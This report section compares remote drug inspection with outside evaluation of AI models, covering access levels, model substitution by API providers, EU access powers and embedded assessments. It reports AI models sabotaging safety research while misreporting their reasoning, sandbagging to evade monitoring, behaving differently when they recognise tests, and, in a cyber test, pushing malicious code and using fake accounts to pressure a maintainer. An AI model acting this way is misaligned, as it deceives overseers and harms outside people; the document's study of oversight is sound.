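Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research, found only eight studies up to March 2021 that had compared monitoring methods while a trial was under way. Its review, *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, concludes with moderate certainty that monitoring adapted to risk is no worse than extensive visiting. The combined result of ADAMON and OPTIMON shows almost no difference, but is compatible with anything from a fifth fewer participants with serious faults to a third more. The review also rates as moderate the certainty of START's finding that dropping visits means missing a small number of serious faults. It rates the certainty of the other comparisons as low or very low.

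Official advice has since moved further towards central methods. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, states that central statistical monitoring has improved several measures of data quality. This is a narrower claim than that it can replace visits, and recent trials still combine the two. In *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)*, a 2025 protocol, the sponsor plans to check electronic data centrally and consent forms on site, although OPTIMON suggests that consent forms are among the easiest things to check remotely. Under a 2026 protocol, *Comparison of immunity-boosting regimens for COVID-19 upon initiation of immunosuppressive therapy (CIRCUIT)*, monitors will visit every six months, and every six to eight weeks at sites with warning signs. One of those signs is fast recruitment, although TEMPER found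 no more serious problems at its high-recruiting sites than elsewhere.

Remote checks can also lead to more travel. In a World Health Organization project on vaccine safety in pregnancy, staff sent over 3,000 data queries and held 226 teleconferences about them. Because of what they learned, they visited sites more often than planned, eventually going to 19 of the 21 (*Operational lessons learned in conducting an international study on pharmacovigilance in pregnancy*).

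### From clinics to drug factories

These trials tested monitoring among people who mostly wanted to get the data right. A clinic has little reason to hide mistakes from a sponsor's monitor, who helps correct them, but a regulator has to allow for the possibility that a company is lying. START found no fraud in either group, so it cannot show which method is better at exposing it. Central monitoring also depends on what sites choose to report. The clinics that wrongly answered "no" about a medical event were presumably careless, but a dishonest company could give the same answer on purpose.

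Statistical checks can expose some kinds of cheating. Stenning and colleagues cite van den Bor and colleagues (2017), who successfully applied a simple central check to trial data known to include fraud. Invented figures can stand out when dozens of clinics are measuring the same thing, but an FDA reviewer reading one plant's test results has much less to compare them with.

The sites in these studies also knew that someone might come. ADAMON's sites expected an audit, and START's monitors made six visits to sites that were meant to go unvisited, because of particular concerns. None of the trials tested what happens when a site can be fairly sure that nobody will come for a year or two, as many foreign drug plants could in 2020 and 2021.

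Clinic monitors also do different work from drug inspectors. They mostly read documents, so the trials provide a good deal of evidence about reviewing records remotely but almost none about watching a worker reach across an open vial on a sterile filling line. Errors also do less damage in a clinical trial than at a drug plant. If a clinic enrols a few ineligible patients, random assignment spreads them across the treatments being compared, and their effect on the result is usually small, whereas a contaminated batch of eye drops harms the people who use it even if every other plant is well run.

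## What an evaluator can and cannot learn through an AI model's API

Outside evaluators of AI models also either check from a distance or look inside, and the developer usually decides which. Many use an application programming interface (API), the software connection through which customers send text to a model and receive its answers. An API makes it easy to test a model thousands of times, but the developer still controls the system that responds.

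### Kinds of access

With API-only access, also known as black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input). Grey-box access gives the evaluator only some of this information.

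Evaluators can also learn from the company itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| API-only | Inputs and outputs | Run standard tests, search for prompts that draw out harmful answers, and repeat questions to see how often the answer changes |
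| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients (figures showing how a small change in the input or weights would alter the output) | Calculate inputs that make the model fail, look for internal signs of what it is representing, and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) |
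| Documents, logs and staff | Code, training data, internal test results, records of use and interviews | Trace a fault to its source, reconstruct an incident, and check whether the company follows its own rules |

Logs matter most after something has gone wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes logs, a model's standing instructions and records of the tools it used as grey-box access. A business that uses another company's model typically has this material, while a regulator investigating an incident typically has only inputs and outputs unless the company cooperates. The business may therefore be better placed than the regulator to work out what happened.

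An API can also provide more than text. A developer could let evaluators run white-box tools on a model remotely without letting them copy its weights, so remote evaluation does not have to be API-only.

### The case that API-only access is too little

Casper and colleagues argue that an evaluator can use queries to show that a model has a fault, but not to rule faults out. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 randomly chosen requests and gets no harmful answers. The true rate of harmful answers could still be about 0.3%, because the usual 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. At that rate, a million similar requests a day would produce about 3,000 harmful answers.

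This limit applies only to requests like those in the sample. Some models have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger could be any five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possibilities, and an evaluator trying a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards.

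An evaluator with white-box access can search for failures more efficiently, using gradients to calculate which changes to an input make them more likely, or altering the model's activations directly. Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that safety training has hidden. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge often remains, and Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of the safety training. An evaluator who can only send prompts may see refusals and conclude that the model lacks the ability.

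Casper and colleagues also give the example of a model that might tell conservative and liberal users what each wants to hear. An API tester can compare answers to the two groups and report no difference so far. A white-box tester could check whether the model's activations show which group a user belongs to. If they don't, this is stronger evidence that the model treats both groups alike, because it can't act on a distinction it doesn't represent. But the tester's tools might have been too weak to find the distinction, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are imperfect.

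With API-only access, it is also hard to tell a model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it, since a refusal may come from either. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

Later work mostly keeps this conclusion but describes more options between the two extremes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate questions. Developers can improve black-box testing considerably without revealing any weights by showing evaluators the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), giving them a version without safety training, and letting them switch off the filters. More time would help too. Outside evaluators had about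 a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Casper also co-authored this later work, so it is not fully independent support. Three of Casper's co-authors on the 2024 paper worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and would benefit from wider access.

An evaluator can learn much more by reading a model's chain of thought as well as its final output. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, placed models partway through work that another model had begun to sabotage. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and in 65% of those cases its reasoning did not match what it told the user. An evaluator who saw only the final output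 could easily have thought the work was honest.

But a chain of thought can also mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, states that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected.

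### The case for testing from outside

A model affects the public through what it writes and does, so there is a good argument for judging it on its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system and works however the system is built. An auditor can easily query an AI system repeatedly, and the answers show how it would behave in practice. Google went further in 2021, claiming while lobbying the EU over the AI Act that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

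Evaluators can find many dangerous capabilities through an API. If a model writes a working cyberattack, they don't need its weights to know that it can. Black-box testers can also get some of the benefits of white-box methods by calculating an attack on an openly available model and then trying it on a closed one. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

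Evaluators can also observe misconduct without access to a model's internals. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, giving it internet access and disabling the usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. All of this was visible to evaluators in the model's actions.

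Deeper access also creates risks. An outsider may be able to work out secret details of a model's design from word probabilities alone. An attacker with access to activations and gradients might reconstruct part of the model or even its weights. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a version without safety training to help with a cyberattack, and that evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally carry trade secrets between them.

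These are mainly reasons to control access carefully. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers while evaluators run white-box tools remotely, or invite evaluators into a secure room on site. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and that AI companies already trust their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. But nobody has yet settled how to design an interface flexible enough for a rigorous audit and secure against theft. Some combinations of seemingly harmless numbers would let a user reconstruct the weights. The safeguards also take up the time of staff who may have little experience running them.

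As with drug inspections, clean results are hard to interpret. A model's answers show how it behaves in practice only if the API provides the same model the public will use and the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

### Whether evaluators get the model that the public gets

An API provider chooses which model answers each request, and the customer sees only the text that comes back. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes for an advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned variant or a different model altogether.

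Some resellers appear to do this. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer access to well-known models, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. Tests of three of the services showed widespread differences in behaviour from the official versions. For some models, statistical fingerprints in the text also suggested that the service was using a different model from the one it claimed.

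Partial substitution is harder to detect. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, an evaluator who makes 200 requests will get about 20 substituted answers, all of which could look normal. Honest providers also run the same model in different ways, which slightly changes the text. A fair test has to allow for all of this variation and still detect substitution.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model even if its temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) were changed. The researchers tried it on 143,955 responses from 26 honest services and seven that ran substitutes. One audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. Other tests that allowed for the same honest variation could not detect 10% substitution with that many requests.

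The test is of limited use for AI oversight because the evaluator has to score the answers with a local copy of the model. That is practical for the two models in the study, which anyone can download, but an outsider testing a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra has no copy to compare with. Providers may also be able to fool such tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass as a stronger one.

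These studies concern resellers and hosting services, which can save money by cheating. They do not show that any leading developer has given safety evaluators a different model from the one it released.

Models also change. Evaluators often test a pre-release version, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a version supplied 20 business days before release may be too different from the final one. An evaluator could save the answers and repeat the questions after release. A clear difference in the answers would show that something had changed, but not whether the change mattered for safety.

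### Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well models can recognise tests. Twelve models read records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and judged which came from tests. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

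The researchers asked the models directly, so the results do not show how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or whether it then acts differently. But they make it harder to trust a test that finds no bad behaviour. In AISI's sabotage study, for example, none of the four models tested started sabotaging safety research on its own initiative. All four could also reliably distinguish AISI's scenarios from real use when asked, so AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

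Experiments on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test have had mixed results. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to make it less likely to treat a situation as a test, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two studies. In one, the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In the other, researchers added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of openly available models, or removed them, with at most a small effect on the models' answers.

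An evaluator needs access to a model's internals to alter its activations. An evaluator who can see the chain of thought can look for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that models which learned about evaluations during training may behave more safely in them without mentioning that they are being tested.

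This uncertainty already limits what evaluators will conclude. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) because the model appeared to recognise the test. According to the trade site Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

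Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test or wrongly believe that everything is part of one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

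According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognising that they were being tested. The test results cannot settle the question, because both explanations predict good behaviour.

### What outputs do not reveal

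Some questions are about what the company did, such as what data it trained the model on, rather than about the model's answers. Without knowing the training data, an evaluator can't easily tell whether a high score reflects ability or whether the test questions were in that data. Casper and colleagues describe audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful material and child abuse content that earlier reviewers had missed. Knowing how much of the data concerns dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, would also help evaluators decide what to test.

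Developers may disclose little of this. In its system card, OpenAI describes Astra's training data only as diverse datasets that it filtered, partly to reduce personal information.

A public API also doesn't let an evaluator examine the models a company uses internally. These may be more capable than the models it sells, have fewer safeguards, or do research that shapes the next model. OpenAI describes strict controls on its internal use of Astra before release, including encrypted copies, monitoring of the model's full activity and a pause on any work that did not comply. An outsider with only API access can't check that description. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring had revealed a gap in coverage that outputs would not have shown.

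*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors examine how a company uses its computing hardware. If the company's records leave a large amount of computing time unexplained, it may have trained or used an undisclosed model, or it may keep poor records. An evaluator who sees only a chatbot's answers could not detect either problem.

### What access the law provides

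The European Commission can request access to a general-purpose AI model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. Under the Commission's *Article 92*, part of the EU's AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a model either when the information it has requested from the developer is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

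The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), go further. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can ask for:

- the model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is in use;
- any level of access that the developer's own employees have.

Developers may not impose technical limits that materially impede an evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds and make a developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Without those logs, it is harder for the developer to learn the test questions and train the model to pass them.

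The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in the previous 12 months, and the experts must protect any business secrets they see. The regulation's list of possible access does not name training data or staff interviews, although the AI Office can ask about internal testing and safeguards in a "structured dialogue" before it requests access. The Commission might not use all of these powers, and could still decide that an API is enough for a particular evaluation.

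The United States has a voluntary framework that grew out of a June 2026 executive order. The order asks companies to share powerful new models with the government before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework tests models' hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). When the White House announced in August that the framework was finished, it did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

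In early November the Trump administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore have no official document showing whether government testers see more than a model's outputs, or how much a clean result should count.

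### Proposed levels for private auditors

Private auditors have no comparable legal powers and depend on what a company agrees to show them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell how much to rely on it.

| Level | Length | Typical access | Ability to detect deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with chains of thought, word scores and control over filters; some internal information and interviews | Cannot detect intentional concealment |
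| AAL-2 | Months or longer | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, computing records and interviews across the company | Can catch selective reporting of test results, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data and continuous monitoring | Can catch most concealment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access to systems, hardware and staff, with unannounced inspections | Should rule out significant deception |

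An evaluator with API-only access, who can only send prompts and read answers, falls below AAL-1, the lowest level on this scale. At AAL-2, auditors would also repeat some of the company's own tests and use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Higher stakes call for deeper access. The lowest level might suit a minor update to an existing model, and the highest might suit a model that is far more capable or whose release depends on the evaluation's result.

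Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with significant investment. They called both dates uncertain.

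## How far the drug experience carries over to AI oversight

Proposals for regulating advanced AI often take the FDA as their model. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton wants an FDA-style approval system for AI. Such proposals are mostly about whether a company should need permission to release a model. The pandemic tested the narrower question of how much an examiner can learn without visiting. That lesson could be useful even if an FDA for AI is a bad idea, because any regulator or private auditor has to decide how much access it needs.

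### Published comparisons with the FDA

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, compares general-purpose AI models mainly with the riskiest class of medical devices. It credits the FDA's success to several powers working together: the agency can demand a wide range of information, in some cases including internal emails, and the company has to prove that its product is safe. Outside scrutiny of OpenAI's GPT-4 was weaker than the FDA's on every dimension the institute compared. The study recommends approval before release, with tiered access to models for regulators and outside evaluators. It also warns that general-purpose models lack the single, narrow use for which the FDA judges a device.

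The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation*, a 2024 memo from a discussion among experts, calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It finds that the FDA's methods fit finished applications better than the general models they are built on, whose possible harms are hard to list in advance. For those models, it suggests studying how financial regulators handle risks to a whole system. But it describes the FDA's role in making companies produce information as valuable, since much of the drug industry was opaque before the agency existed.

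The most detailed critique is Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI* (2024). Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. He and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, knows which harms to measure, can see that companies are running tests, and can catch those that skip the process. They doubt that AI meets these conditions yet, but do not rule out that it could. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their work, still urges governments to seriously consider approval for the most advanced models.

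Other critics object to the delay that approval causes. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to a remark by Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, that the government might require advanced models to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The article notes that the FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after Europe did. The public blames the agency for harmful drugs but rarely for deaths among patients waiting for a drug to be approved. The article adds that requiring approval for AI models would favour large companies and might violate free-speech law.

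These objections to holding a model back apply less to inspection. Evaluators can examine a company while its model is on sale, as surveillance inspectors do with drug makers. The American debate has also moved towards other designs. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that industry and government could soon agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. Such a body would face the same choice between testing a model from outside and examining the company.

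### Matching the tools

The table pairs each drug inspection tool with its nearest AI counterpart, based on what each lets an examiner see. The pairings and the argument drawn from them are inferences from how the tools work.

| Drug oversight | AI oversight | What the examiner sees | What the examiner can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product sampling | API queries | The finished product | How the company made it and what else the company does |
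| Records request | Safety documents that the developer submits | The company's written account | Anything unrecorded or left out |
| Live video | Supervised screen sharing | Systems and staff, as the company presents them | Anything off screen |
| On-site inspection | Outside staff working inside the company | Systems, records and staff at first hand | Anything the terms of access exclude |

API-only access is more like product sampling than remote inspection. A laboratory that tests a bottle learns what is in it, and an evaluator who sends prompts learns how a model answers. Neither sees the company's procedures, failed tests or staff. Even with a records request, the most basic remote inspection tool, the FDA could ask for a list of every batch and every discrepancy a plant had investigated.

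As GAO noted, sampling does not confirm that a company followed manufacturing standards. Similarly, an API test that finds no problems does not confirm that a developer monitored the AI agents it uses internally, investigated warning signs or followed its own safety policy.

The partial success of remote drug inspection therefore does not support API-only access. Inspectors who made significant findings remotely had records, screen sharing and interviews, and even with these they considered remote work second best. An evaluator with only an API has none of them.

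Querying a model through an API is only partly like sampling a drug. A laboratory can measure a tablet's ingredients, while an API evaluator sees only the model's responses. White-box access is closer to laboratory testing, although it too reveals little about how the company behaves. Tablets may also differ from one another, whereas a developer can run many identical copies of a model, so the evaluator has to sample different requests rather than copies of the model.

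One reason for inspecting drug plants applies less to AI. Any new batch of a drug may go wrong, while a developer trains a model once and copies it. Inspecting AI development still matters because developers use models before release and some safeguards are not part of the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents, such as one involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in wider access, but its point about timing is sound, since a test at release comes too late to prevent harm during development.

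### Which AI hazards are like methanol

Sampling worked for methanol in hand sanitiser because the FDA knew what to look for and had a reliable test. It could take bottles at the border, so the company did not choose the sample, and testing a bottle did not change what was in it. Testing AI models through their APIs should work well for hazards that share these features.

Some AI hazards can be tested almost as directly as a drug. If a policy forbids a model to answer certain questions about making weapons, an evaluator can ask those questions and check the answers. The evaluator can do this from an ordinary customer's account, much as an inspector might buy a bottle of medicine in a shop. The developer could then rig the result only by recognising the questions or the customer.

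Faults in narrow applications are also fairly easy to test for. An evaluator can compare a program's readings of medical scans with confirmed diagnoses. *Certified Safe* notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, which supports the AI Now Institute's view that the agency's methods fit applications best.

A good methanol test is informative whether the result is positive or negative, but a test for a dangerous AI ability is that clear only when the result is positive. A model that carries out a cyberattack in a test has the ability, but a model that fails may also have it and fail only because of poor prompts or safety training.

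Many other AI hazards have no agreed test. Carpenter and Ezell contrast these hazards with liver damage from drugs. Regulators know that many drugs strain the liver, and they know how to measure the damage and estimate its likelihood. AI evaluators mostly look for failures that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

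An AI hazard can become more like methanol once an incident has revealed it and evaluators have written a test for it. But passing the test may mean less for a model than for a drug, because removing the methanol solves the problem, while training a model to pass may correct only its answers to the test questions.

### What carries over

Drug inspection shows that what examiners find depends heavily on who chooses what they see. The same problem has already appeared in AI, where companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them in what they call embedded assessments. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading companies committed in September 2026 to giving evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire,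 METR and Transluce.

The arrangements are narrower than the commitment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access" to find out whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

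NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. An evaluator working in the company's offices can therefore still have too little access.

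Embedded assessments resemble on-site inspections, but legally they are closer to the FDA's voluntary video sessions. An FDA inspector can treat refusal of an on-site inspection as a violation, while OpenAI's assessors depend on what the company agreed to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot partly because it was voluntary, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

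Drug regulators' experience suggests that legal power matters at least as much as cameras or software. The FDA relied heavily on records requests, which companies had to answer, and hardly used video sessions, which were voluntary. The AI Now Institute argues that a regulator has most influence before a product goes on sale, when the company needs its permission. That influence fades afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

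The power to demand records is also of little use if companies never had to keep them. The FDA could act on a missing glycerin test because the rules required manufacturers to do the test and keep the result. Carpenter and Ezell describe AI developers' documentation as inconsistent and incomplete, and note that some companies may not record the details of internal tests. A regulator that wants to request records from AI developers would first have to specify which tests they must run and which results they must keep, including failures.

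Advance notice gives AI companies time to prepare, just as it does drug plants. A developer that knows when evaluators will arrive and what they will examine can pause a risky project or tighten its monitoring until they leave. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Casper, and others) recommends continuous assessments with public reports at least every quarter. A company would find it harder to keep up such temporary changes for a year than for a week, although it could still keep permanent secrets from assessors with limited access.

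Evaluators who cannot avoid limits on their work can at least publish them. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limitations of Apollo's work. Like the words "Distant Assessment" on a European GMP certificate, this helps readers decide how far to trust a good result. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for openness about access at every leading company. It also calls for evaluators to keep editorial control and take no payment that depends on what they find.

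A clean result should count for less where someone could be hiding the fault. In the invented example at the start of this report, 10 of 100 plants had a serious problem, and the check caught 80% of them, so about 2% of the plants that passed had a serious problem. If concealment cut the catch rate to 10%, that share would rise to about 9%. The evidence from drug inspection does not provide real figures for AI, but it suggests that evaluators should state their confidence separately for each hazard, since the same access may be good enough for one and nearly useless for another.

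### Where the comparison breaks down

Many of the weaknesses of video inspection arise because a drug plant is a physical place. Inspectors couldn't smell the plant or see the ceiling, and they lost the video signal inside metal refrigerators. These problems don't apply to an AI model, because its weights, logs and test results are computer files, and an evaluator with the right permissions can read the same files from another country.

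For AI, then, where examiners work probably matters less than what they are allowed to access. An examiner in the building with a restricted account may learn less than one abroad with full access. Being on site still has advantages, such as talking to staff, and GovAI adds that embedded assessments can give deeper access under stronger security controls.

Digital evidence is also easier to copy accurately. A copy of a log file can match the original exactly, while a scan of a paper record may hide correction fluid. But the original log may be incomplete, because a company could delete entries before an evaluator arrives or never switch on logging, much as Intas did not use its instrument's ability to store results.

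Cryptography could help with some of this. A developer can compute a hash of a model, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one of the model's weights. If the developer gives the evaluator the hash during the test, the evaluator can later check whether a model file is the one it tested. Some chips can also sign a statement of which software they are running, which could show that the public is getting the model that the evaluator tested. Similar methods can make it hard to alter a log without being noticed.

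A drug plant has nothing as good as a model hash or a signed log to prove that a tablet in a shop came from the process an inspector watched. But a matching hash shows only that two models are identical, and a signed log shows only what the system recorded. Neither shows whether the model is safe or whether the company has another one elsewhere.

An undisclosed model is the AI equivalent of a shadow factory, but it may be easier to detect from outside. Carpenter and Ezell point out that training an advanced model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it may notice. They would be less likely to notice if developers learned to train such models with much less computing power.

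The largest difference is that a model may behave differently when it is tested. Factory workers may behave better while an inspector watches, but that does not change the tablets they have already made. A model that recognises a test could behave well throughout it, even if the company is honest. Running more tests would not help much, because the model could recognise those too. Evaluators therefore need tests that more closely resemble real use, records of real use, or access to the model's internals. Drug inspection offers little guidance on any of these.

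AI models also change faster than drugs. European regulators normally rely on a GMP certificate for up to three years, while *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* estimates that models are often released and retired within 10 to 15 months. Customers can also change a model's behaviour by training it further or connecting it to other software. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask what would count as a new product. The question matters for inspections too, because an evaluator's findings on one version may be weak evidence about the next.

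Finally, a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and does no further harm, but a developer can keep using a model that fails its tests, and others might steal the file. Withholding approval would keep the model off the market, but the regulator would still need another way to find out what the company was doing with it.
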